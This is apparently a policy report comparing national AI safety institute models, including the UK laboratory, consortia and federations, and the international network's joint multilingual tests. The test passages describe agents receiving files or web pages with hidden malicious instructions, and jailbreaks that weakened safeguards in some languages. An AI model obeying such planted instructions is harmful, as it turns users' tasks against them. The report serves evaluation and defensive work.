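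Pre-release testing has led developers to make changes. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. A university could have found some of these after the release, but the public would already have been using the model.

Having testers in government also lets ministers get advice quickly, without first writing a call for proposals. In late 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed with AISI the possibility that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. He then asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

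### The laboratory's own spokes

AISI also pays outsiders to do research. Its systemic safety grants, awarded in April 2025, fund work on the effects of AI on institutions and infrastructure. Universities, companies and non-profits sent over 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Each project received up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million.

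Two public research funders ran the review, so AISI could use the judgement of 150 people without employing them. AISI made the final choice. This arrangement made sensible use of a small expert staff, since reading 300 applications would have taken its researchers away from testing.

Universities took part in 17 of the 20 projects. The Alan Turing Institute, a health technology company called Newtons Tree, and the science centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator led the other three. The Turing Institute studied AI-generated disinformation during security incidents. The regulator's centre is studying AI at sites such as chemical plants, where it has inspectors and accident records that AISI lacks. A team at Queen Mary University of London planned to work on AI risks in workplaces, and one at Glasgow and Edinburgh on the privacy risks of wearable devices. None of these subjects requires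 access to an unreleased model. AISI has therefore given outside groups work that depends on knowledge of a particular setting and kept the work that depends on developers' secrets.

The Alignment Project is larger and more technical. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Besides AISI, the funders included the Canadian and Australian institutes, two British public research bodies, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and several companies, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

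In one economics project, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how to set rules and incentives for AI systems, including what they should remember. Unlike a human employee, an AI system can be built to forget, so a designer could stop it from using what it learned in one negotiation to take advantage of someone in the next. In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution. Developers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on. AISI would have struggled to hire these professors permanently, so these projects are good evidence for combining a laboratory with grants.

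OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. AISI tests OpenAI's models, so the money creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, even though reviewers outside the company assess the proposals. A university researcher who hopes for a second grant might also hesitate to criticise a company that helped pay for the first.

The alignment awards are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the research. The systemic safety projects were due to report findings within 12 months, but by late October 2026 the institute's blog had no post on the results of either programme. In February AISI planned to open another alignment round that summer, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Universities cannot keep a research group together when funding is this uncertain. A laboratory that wants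 reliable spokes has to fund them as steadily as it funds its own staff.

### What outside assessments found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, praised AISI's "world-leading work" in a July 2026 assessment, according to CEPA. CEPA adds that governments, companies and researchers depend on AISI's evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. But the assessment also found that AISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when models cause harm.

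This criticism concerns what happens after a test. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the developer released it anyway, the institute could only warn ministers. The GPT-5 case shows that a developer will fix faults that testing finds if it can do so before launch. It is weaker evidence that a developer would delay a launch by six months to fix a fault while a competitor released its own model.

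*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI "highly effective" and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but says its reliance on early access puts its way of working under threat. A House of Commons committee reported in November 2026 that AISI was an internationally recognised centre of expertise and that Britain also needed a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator could delay or prohibit a release.

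Keeping the laboratory and the regulator apart has advantages for both. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. A company's engineers might speak less freely to laboratory staff who could ban their product. A separate regulator with a legal right to demand a model would not need the company's goodwill, but it would still need someone to assess whether the model was dangerous. A country that regulates frontier AI therefore has more use for a good laboratory than one that does not.

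### When access failed

The main weakness of the British model became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although American testers had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

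The developers may still have had confidence in AISI, but they are American companies, and their own government wanted to see the models first. The American testing agency has a much smaller budget than AISI, so access does not depend on money and expertise alone. India's cyber agency had already lost access to an earlier Mythos model. In July, Oxford researchers had warned British MPs that the country could not rely on continued access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

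On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped secure it. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

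This gives some support to the case for a government laboratory. AISI regained its access within weeks because ministers could raise the matter with the US government, which a university could not have done. A consortium or a hub with a small staff would have needed the same ministers to intervene and would have had less to offer in return. AISI's record of useful findings gives both the developers and the US government a reason to cooperate.

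They are less able to answer the objection that AISI never controlled its access to the models. A law like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes would help if a company refused to share a model, because Britain could block the model's sale there. It would help much less if the US government forbade the company to share the model. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise governments to negotiate guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would be more secure than a company's promise, though a later American administration could still withdraw them.

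Developers can also become important suppliers. Britain's new biosecurity initiative, which is separate from AISI, will have £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. If the companies stopped contributing, the initiative could lose more than half its resources.

### Cost, pay and copying the model

AISI is expensive compared with other safety institutes. India's five-year allocation for safe and trusted AI is under £2 million at recent exchange rates, which would fund AISI for about ten days. A government with that budget cannot build a laboratory like AISI, even if the case for one is strong.

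The cost of testing can be reduced. This is a more useful reply to concerns about expense than the usual one, that mistakes cost more, which is true but doesn't tell a finance ministry how much to spend. AISI has published a tool called optstop that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. To estimate a model's success rate on a task with a standard error of 5 percentage points, testers need 100 runs if the model succeeds half the time, but only 19 if it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Stopping early on the easy tasks leaves more money for those with less certain results.

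Low government pay is another common objection. AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Still, AISI has recruited well. Even if all 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22 per cent of the annual budget, so a government that can afford such a laboratory could probably afford to pay somewhat more. The obstacle may be that it would then have to pay other public employees more too.

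Staff hired from developers may own shares in the companies they test, which creates a conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and may now be worth $900 billion. Few candidates could afford to give up that much, and a strict rule on shareholdings would exclude some of the best of them.

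Britain also had an unusual supply of AI talent. AISI recruited from DeepMind, which is based in London, and from other leading laboratories. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributes its success to early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Another government can quickly copy AISI's software, but it cannot copy these conditions.

In a country with few specialists, a central laboratory could do harm. If only 40 people in the country could evaluate a frontier model properly and the laboratory hired 25 of them, the universities would lose most of the people who train the next generation, and the laboratory would soon have nobody to recruit. Part-time posts and two-year secondments would reduce the damage but make the testing less continuous.

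Such a country could start with a smaller laboratory. AISI has released Inspect and parts of its other software, so a new team does not have to write everything itself. Australia opened its own institute in 2026, a year after AISI's chief technology officer visited the country to meet its leaders. A team of 15 or 20 could test open-weight models without any developer's consent and concentrate on the one or two dangers that matter most locally. For India, that might mean testing whether safeguards fail when users mix Hindi and English. The team could publish its results, build a reputation and then ask developers for early access to their models.

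Borrowed testing software comes with assumptions about what to test. Chaudhuri complains that tests designed in London or San Francisco poorly reflect the languages, markets and risks of developing countries. A small laboratory that only reran British tests would not answer that complaint. It would need people who know where those tests fail, and in India many such people already work at the universities that applied to be spokes.

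## The case for a consortium or a federation of existing bodies

Even a small national laboratory would take many of its people from universities, companies and other public agencies. Supporters of a consortium or a federation would leave those people where they are and have the government convene or link their employers. They think a new institute would duplicate the work of bodies that already test software, set standards or defend networks. They also distrust paid spokes, which have an incentive to do whatever earns the next payment.

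Members join a consortium because they want what it produces, and they can leave when they no longer want it. Public bodies in a federation cannot leave as easily, but they may work on the shared programme only when their other duties allow.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory partly supports the point about payment. A bank that uses AI to assess loans loses money if the test it helped to design does not work, so nobody has to pay it for each benchmark. The bank has less reason to look for errors that mostly harm others. If its model wrongly rejects a good applicant, the bank loses only a little profit, but the applicant may be unable to buy a house. An unpaid consortium also spares its convener disputes over money, such as the questions members of Congress asked NIST in 2023 about its research awards.

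### The American consortium

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 8 February 2024, according to NIST. In its call for members, NIST had argued that AI was developing so quickly that the new institute needed close contact with the people who build and use it. The first members included Apple, Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions (NIST, 2024).

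According to NIST, the research agreement that members sign requires them to name everyone who contributes, even informally, and a new colleague cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment. These rules let the agency know who is handling shared material, but they would probably deter a professor from bringing in a student for two weeks.

During 2024, consortium members worked with government scientists on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* reports that the consortium had more than 290 members by that December, when they first met in person. Some presented findings on a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage AI risks. Others covered ways to evaluate whether a model could help someone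 misuse chemistry or biology, and the difficulty of preventing misuse of models that companies offer as a service. Much of this work was preparatory; the work on safeguards, for example, had produced a list of challenges and next steps.

The consortium then seems to have done little for some time. NIST had expected to open applications to new members in 2025 but did so only in May 2026. In July 2026 it told members that activities would "resume in earnest" in August.

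In 2025 the government had also turned the institute that the consortium was meant to support into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By March 2026 the center had five focus areas, which NIST (2026) presented to an advisory committee. Two concern security: helping Americans deploy AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries. The others are spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China.

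In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was looking for AI experts to help with 17 tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan had given it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. It planned to find them through federal hiring, guest researcher posts and work with non-profits. It has also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release (CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

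Those agreements weaken one argument for a consortium, that developers who join will contribute their models. All three companies were on the consortium's list in October 2026, yet the center made separate agreements with them to test their unreleased models. A developer that would hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen spokes has even more reason not to share it with almost 200 members, some of them its competitors.

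The renamed consortium has six task groups.

| Task group | Planned work | Likely users |
|---|---|---|
| Zero drafts | Early drafts of standards for testing and evaluating AI systems | Private standards bodies |
| Annotation | A toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI | NIST's own assessment programme |
| Evaluation methods | A ranking of the gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Researchers and those who fund them |
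| BENGAL | Ways to reduce misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks in language models | Intelligence analysts |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Developers and their customers |
| Chemical and biological security | Shared findings on how to measure and evaluate AI's relevance to these risks | Evaluators in government and companies |

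Only the last group keeps its name from the original consortium, and NIST describes it as "restarting", which is some evidence against the view that members will carry on with work they value. The companies and universities in the group could have kept meeting without NIST, but they would have lost the government scientists who took part and the agreement that covered the members' cooperation.

By 20 October 2026 NIST listed about 190 members, a third fewer than in December 2024. Of the 22 members whose names began with A in the first list, seven remained, including Amazon, Anthropic and Apple. Accenture, the Allen Institute for AI, the trade unions' institute and American University's business school were among those no longer listed.

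NIST has published the list without explaining why membership fell. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the consortium's new aims and its limits on publicity. Some may have objected to the aims, while others may have lost interest after a long wait or still been dealing with the paperwork. Whatever the reason, members who bring their own resources can take them elsewhere, so a convener that changes the consortium's aims has to persuade them to stay.

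### South Korea's smaller version

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024 and launched a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies on the same day. The institute belongs to ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to reach about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

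At that size the institute can deal with its members individually. In 2024 the American institute had one employee for every 24 consortium members, although other NIST employees helped. South Korea planned for slightly more than one employee per member. Kim Myung-joo, the Korean institute's first director, said each company and university had presented what it could contribute. The institute could then match a company that had data on fraud with a university that wanted to study it, which is much harder with 290 members.

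Korea AISI's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* describes small, detailed research projects whose findings would inform national and international discussions of safety rules. The consortium would advise the government and receive policy direction from it. This seems similar to a hub-and-spoke model, except that the institute's description mentions no payments. If the government's priorities differ from those of the members, the institute can only ask them to help.

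The published work that draws on members is modest. In March 2026 the institute released the official Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by experts from many countries. Institute staff prepared the translation and added examples of Korean law and technology from consortium members (Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026)). Korean officials will find this useful, but members could supply the examples without running experiments.

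The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast. For the third, it mapped the links between keywords in three months of news coverage, and a group of experts turned the results into three scenarios, according to Korea AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026). "Regulation" ranked first on two of the measures. The forecast describes what journalists wrote about more reliably than it predicts what AI systems will do, and a small team could produce it without a consortium.

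Access to frontier models seems to depend on direct agreements. In June 2026, South Korea became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

Korean members may soon have stronger reasons to take part. According to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025), the institute was preparing a national AI safety plan in December 2025, before the country's AI Basic Act took effect early the next year. A company that must comply with a law gains more from helping to write the tests for it than from discussing safety in general, but it also has more reason to make those tests easy to pass.

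### Federations in France and Japan

France inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025, the day after India announced its institute. Its members already had much of the expertise that India's hub will have to find. LNE, the metrology laboratory, had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. A new institute would need many years to build that experience, so the argument against duplication is strongest here.

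INESIA has no legal structure of its own, so the two government offices that lead it presumably cannot employ people or sign contracts in its name, and its members must pay most of the costs. This makes INESIA cheap to set up, but if LNE wants to buy computers for a shared project, either LNE or a ministry that agrees to help has to pay for them.

French agencies could publish together before INESIA had time to achieve anything. In February 2025 the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, led a joint analysis of the cyber risks of AI (*Développer la confiance dans l’IA*, 2025). Experts from INESIA's other three founding members contributed, as did two bodies that are not founding members, the data protection authority and a defence AI agency. German and Canadian agencies were among the co-signatories of the English version. The analysis is good evidence that existing bodies can produce something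 useful together. It also raises the question of what INESIA adds, since ANSSI could evidently recruit all these partners for a single publication without INESIA.

A coordinating office can help if it tracks who is doing what and how much it costs. The French state's record on AI is not entirely reassuring, because it launched the €1.1 billion second phase of its national AI strategy without a prior evaluation, according to a report published by Vie publique, a government information service.

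A larger federation supports Japan's institute. The Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies set its direction through a liaison conference and a steering committee. Five research and technology bodies have signed partnership agreements, and one of them, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), houses the secretariat of about 30 people. AISI Japan's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), describes these arrangements.

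The secretariat is short of money. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について*, its supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year was ¥380 million, about a fiftieth of what Britain's institute started with. Some of the 31 staff also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a large research institute.

It has nevertheless published a lot. By March 2026 it had revised its guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, and had written others on data quality and on responding to incidents. In September 2025 it released a free, open-source tool that turns the first two guides into tests. With the guides alone, companies had to choose the questions, build the datasets and decide how to score the answers, and the institute found that this was discouraging them from testing at all.

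The federation's effect on the partner bodies' work is harder to establish. AISI Japan's *AISIパートナーシップにおけるAIの安全性に係る取組の紹介* (2025) lists 20 of their projects. The National Institute of Informatics has six, including a safety dataset for language models, a large evaluation by human judges and automated multi-turn red-teaming. RIKEN is studying why adversarial attacks work. These projects are relevant, but the partners might well have done them without the federation, as with the projects of China's network. A joint result that needed two partners' data would be better evidence of the federation's effect.

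The institute says in its annual report that it is a "virtual organisation" whose many participating bodies have different rules for handling information. An analyst who wants to show a suspicious test result to colleagues at RIKEN and the police agency may first have to work out whose rules apply. The institute also says that the layers of governance make it difficult to respond flexibly.

Japan is keeping its federation but adding a small laboratory at the centre, partly because neither coordination at home nor its original plan to use foreign evaluations gave it the ability to test models itself. A plan that the cabinet approved in December 2025 would immediately double the institute's staff to about 60, the number the annual report gives for the American institute. The institute also intends to build facilities for third-party evaluation and use them to test how people could misuse frontier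 models.

### Getting someone to do the dull work

Safety research depends on work that few people want to do, such as keeping test questions up to date, agreeing on definitions, rerunning old tests on new models and describing datasets in a standard way. A hub can pay a spoke to do this work and a laboratory can assign it to an employee, but a convener has to find volunteers.

NIST's documentation templates are an example. If they took 100 days to write and saved each of 190 members five days, the members would save 950 days in total, but no member would gain from writing them alone. NIST could ask 50 members for two days each, which would leave each of them three days better off. Each would do better still by letting the other 49 do the work. NIST could remove idle members from the group, but it could not stop them from using a template it had published.

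Recognition can persuade people to volunteer, but under NIST's limits on publicity, a company that spent months on the templates could not publicize its work. The rule makes sense for an agency that doesn't want to appear to endorse products. But a convener with no funding to give can offer little else besides early knowledge of what the guidance will contain.

Federations have an advantage with tedious work, because a member agency may already have a duty to do it. Careful measurement, for example, is already central to the work of LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory. Federations have more difficulty with tasks that fall outside every agency's remit. If no member has a duty to maintain a benchmark for AI agents that use both web browsers and industrial equipment, each can reasonably expect another to do it.

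In Japan the centre often does such work itself. One of its staff chaired the committees that drafted two Japanese industrial standards on AI, and each committee met six times in a year. It also helps run the panel that updates the government's AI guidelines for business. Both tasks are slow and depend on paid staff.

The institute's attempts to share such work have moved more slowly. In October 2025 it launched a project in which organisations from across Japan would build safety benchmarks for language models together. By the end of the financial year, the project's sub-groups were discussing the design and preparing sample data. That is respectable progress for six months, but the harder stage will come when someone has to check thousands of answers by hand. A convener should probably have a budget for such work, even if it pays for nothing else.

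### Who shapes the guidance

About half of the members on NIST's October 2026 list are companies, and around 40 are universities or parts of them. Several trade associations are also members, including the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, so some companies are in effect represented twice. The list also includes critics and independent testers, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the evaluation group METR.

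Staff time probably matters more than numbers. A large developer can send two engineers to each of the six task groups, whereas a charity with five employees would struggle to join one. A developer that stood to save 150 days would also willingly spend 100 days writing all the documentation templates, but it would include the details it already records and leave out those it would rather not disclose. Without funding, the easiest way to get dull work done is to let the member with the most to gain do it, and that member may be the one the guidance is supposed to constrain.

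Government has had at least as much influence on the American consortium's direction. NIST says it chose some focus areas according to "current domestic priorities". The new remit includes promoting the use of American AI, and Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes the center as industry's primary point of contact within the government. Companies may welcome these changes, but the changes followed a presidential order and the AI Action Plan. A consortium, like a government laboratory, therefore cannot guarantee that a new administration will keep to the original purpose.

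The Asian institutes are open about wanting to help industry. Kim promised that safety rules would not become obstacles for Korean companies. About ten companies advise Japan's institute on how to develop its evaluation tool, and its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group SOMPO. Companies that use the tool can identify impractical tests that a civil servant might miss, but they can also call a test impractical because their product fails it. To deal with this, the institute could publish each objection with the institute's response and have people with no product to sell decide which tests to keep.

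Defenders of the consortium reply that guidance is useful only if companies follow it, and that companies are more likely to follow guidance they helped to write. This can justify accepting a weaker guideline. If all companies are equally risky, a strict guideline that removes 60 per cent of the harm at each company that adopts it, but that only 30 per cent adopt, prevents 18 per cent of the total harm. A weaker guideline that removes 30 per cent of the harm at each adopting company, and that 80 per cent adopt, prevents 24 per cent.

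Evidence for the effect on adoption is still limited. More than 30 organisations take part in Japan's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and certification. The certification group has published a report on how to assess systems in which people and machines work together (AISI Japan's *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開*). About 100 people attended a public meeting on the evaluation tool in February 2026. These figures show interest, but a count of companies that ran the tool before releasing a product would be more informative. In the United States, NIST could count the members that use the voluntary reporting template and compare them with similar companies that never joined. Even this comparison would not prove that membership caused any difference, because companies that join may already be more careful.

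The calculation also assumes that harm is spread evenly, which may be roughly true of biased hiring software but is not true of the most dangerous capabilities. If one developer accounts for most of the risk, its decision matters more than the average. NIST's list includes the leading American developers but none of the Chinese companies behind the open-weight models that AISI tested in 2026, so the guidance would not cover them even if every member followed it.

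## Foreign partners: through the hub or directly

No country's guidance reaches every developer whose models its people use, so governments also work with institutes abroad. In a hub-and-spoke model, they must decide whether the hub handles all foreign work or universities and companies may find their own partners.

Routing everything through the hub lets a country present a single position to foreign partners. Suppose two Indian universities test the same model in Hindi, one with a partner in Singapore and the other with a partner in Canada, and get refusal rates of 82 and 74 per cent for harmful requests. The partners would want to know which figure India's government accepts, and a hub that had seen both sets of data could explain the difference. A hub can also hold back dangerous results and bargain for the whole country, for example by offering language expertise in return for access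 to a model.

Direct contact removes two intermediaries, since a question from a tester in Chennai to one in Toronto would otherwise pass through both countries' hubs, as would the reply. Researchers who know each other can also keep working together when their governments fall out, provided that they use public models and data and don't need anything a government controls. When the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, for example, a professor in California could not have given a colleague in Delhi access to them.

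### The international network

The main official channel is the international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They signed a mission statement at that meeting, which also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content, as Jackson reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024).

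In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety" but fairly describes the members' earlier work, since they had used their joint tests mainly to compare methods.

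The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guidance. It advises third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

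Some members also published their own papers. France's INESIA advised testers with small budgets to first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Canada's institute recommended disclosing an evaluation's purpose and methods, but not details such as biological test questions or successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). A hub that followed the Canadian advice could let its spokes discuss methods freely with foreign partners and restrict only the dangerous details.

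The members are formally equal. Britain's job as coordinator is to help shape the work, and each country supplies its own staff. Their roles in the joint tests have been less equal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes the recorded role of every member in the network's three published exercises. Singapore and Britain led at least part of each exercise and ran models in all three. Australia ran models in two, without leading. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs.

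Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada is much richer than Kenya but has a similar position, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Public documents may leave out some of the participants' work and do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

In practice, the network sets up a temporary hub for each test. The lead country decides how to score the answers but cannot order another country to translate anything, and the spokes fund their own work.

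### Three joint tests

| Published | Leads | Models tested | Languages | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of the tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan for languages, Britain for cyber security | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Ten | Prompts on five kinds of harm, and two sets of hacking tasks |
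| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for cyber security | Two unnamed models in each part | Nine | 156 agent tasks in each language, and 119 hacking tasks |

The first exercise was a trial run with easy, well-known benchmarks. In the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's run, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the American institute's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

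The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found they had extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and had set different limits on the length of the model's responses. A model that reaches the limit just before stating the right answer gets no credit for it. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from about 90 per cent to 96.2 per cent.

The reading test includes questions that can't be answered from the text, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. This time the scores differed because the teams chose to instruct the model differently. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining its instructions. The other two gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The British score is probably closer to what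 a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user could get. If this had been a test of a dangerous skill with a limit of 80, only the American score would have exceeded it.

A foreign test score is of little use without a record of how the testers obtained it. The three institutes resolved their disagreement about mathematics because their engineers met every week and exchanged code and logs. If hubs had exchanged only final scores, they could not have explained the 6.5-point gap. A government that wants foreign work to go through its hub should still let the engineers who ran the test, wherever they work, talk to their counterparts abroad.

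In the test of multilingual ability, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The American team had written all its examples of reasoning in English, which may have widened the gap. This was one reason the network recruited native speakers for its second exercise.

For that exercise, members produced more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran them on both models in all ten languages and used a third model as an automated judge. People fluent in each language then checked the judge's decisions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. In five languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user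 and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in Telugu, although developers have less Telugu text to train on. A government therefore cannot assume that an automated judge will work in its language just because plenty of text exists.

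Britain also tested Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and on one that France had developed for its own use. The members saved time by agreeing on the prompts beforehand, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). They warned against treating the exercise as evidence that either model was safe to release.

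The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which can use tools to carry out tasks. Some of the tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of the two agents passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 per cent. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools.

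Small differences between languages could easily be due to chance. The better agent's average pass rate was 46 per cent, and at that rate a result based on 156 tasks has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the results in two languages are treated as separate samples, they would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The two automated judges did worse than the judge in the second exercise. They disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they were usually too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

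In the cyber security part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two models ten attempts at each task. On the easier of the two benchmarks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 tasks. A single team can therefore get different results by repeating the same test, and an institute that ran each task once could easily mistake luck for a difference between models.

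The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the testers used the American centre's version of one of the hacking benchmarks because the centre had published the code. This modestly supports the view that open technical work can continue despite a gap in official cooperation. It also shows that a government body can provide such work as well as a university can.

### Who checks the lead?

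Singapore's low mathematics score was noticed because two other institutes had run the same test. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the language tests itself, and only the Japanese and Mandarin versions were independently rerun, by Japan and Australia. In the third, France and South Korea ran variations, mostly with other models. A single lead saves time and avoids accidental differences, but an error in the lead's software could now affect every language unnoticed.

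Another member could rerun a random sample as a safeguard, which would take fewer resources than repeating everything. If a fault spoils 6 per cent of the answers, a sample of 60 has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled answer. The second team would still have to read the logs to distinguish the fault from ordinary variation between runs. Kenya or Canada could do this without leading an exercise, and their staff would get practice in running models.

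### India outside the network

India is not a member of the network, but it supported the AI safety statement that ministers issued in Seoul in 2024. That autumn, Sahiba hoped that India would open the first safety institute in the Global South and act as a bridge to richer countries. Kenya joined the network a month later.

The network tested Telugu in its second and third exercises and Hindi in the third, although no Indian institution took part as a member. The automated judges were least reliable in a group of languages that included these two, so the members would probably have benefited from more Indian reviewers. India also had no say in how to score the answers.

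India could take part in the network before its own institute opens, if the existing members agree to admit it. Australia joined in 2024 but opened its institute only in 2026. In the meantime, its government drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). That was enough for Australia to run its own tests in Mandarin. India's electronics ministry could similarly draw on language specialists from one of the technical institutes. The specialists would work directly with foreign engineers, and the ministry would remain responsible for India's commitments.

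India has already combined the two routes in health. In September 2025, IndiaAI and a digital health institute of the Indian Council of Medical Research signed an agreement with HealthAI, an international agency that runs a network of health regulators. The parties will share information about medical AI, and the network also includes Britain and Singapore (HealthAI, 2025). The health researchers know how hospitals use these systems, and IndiaAI can represent the national AI programme. The agreement does not cover frontier models.

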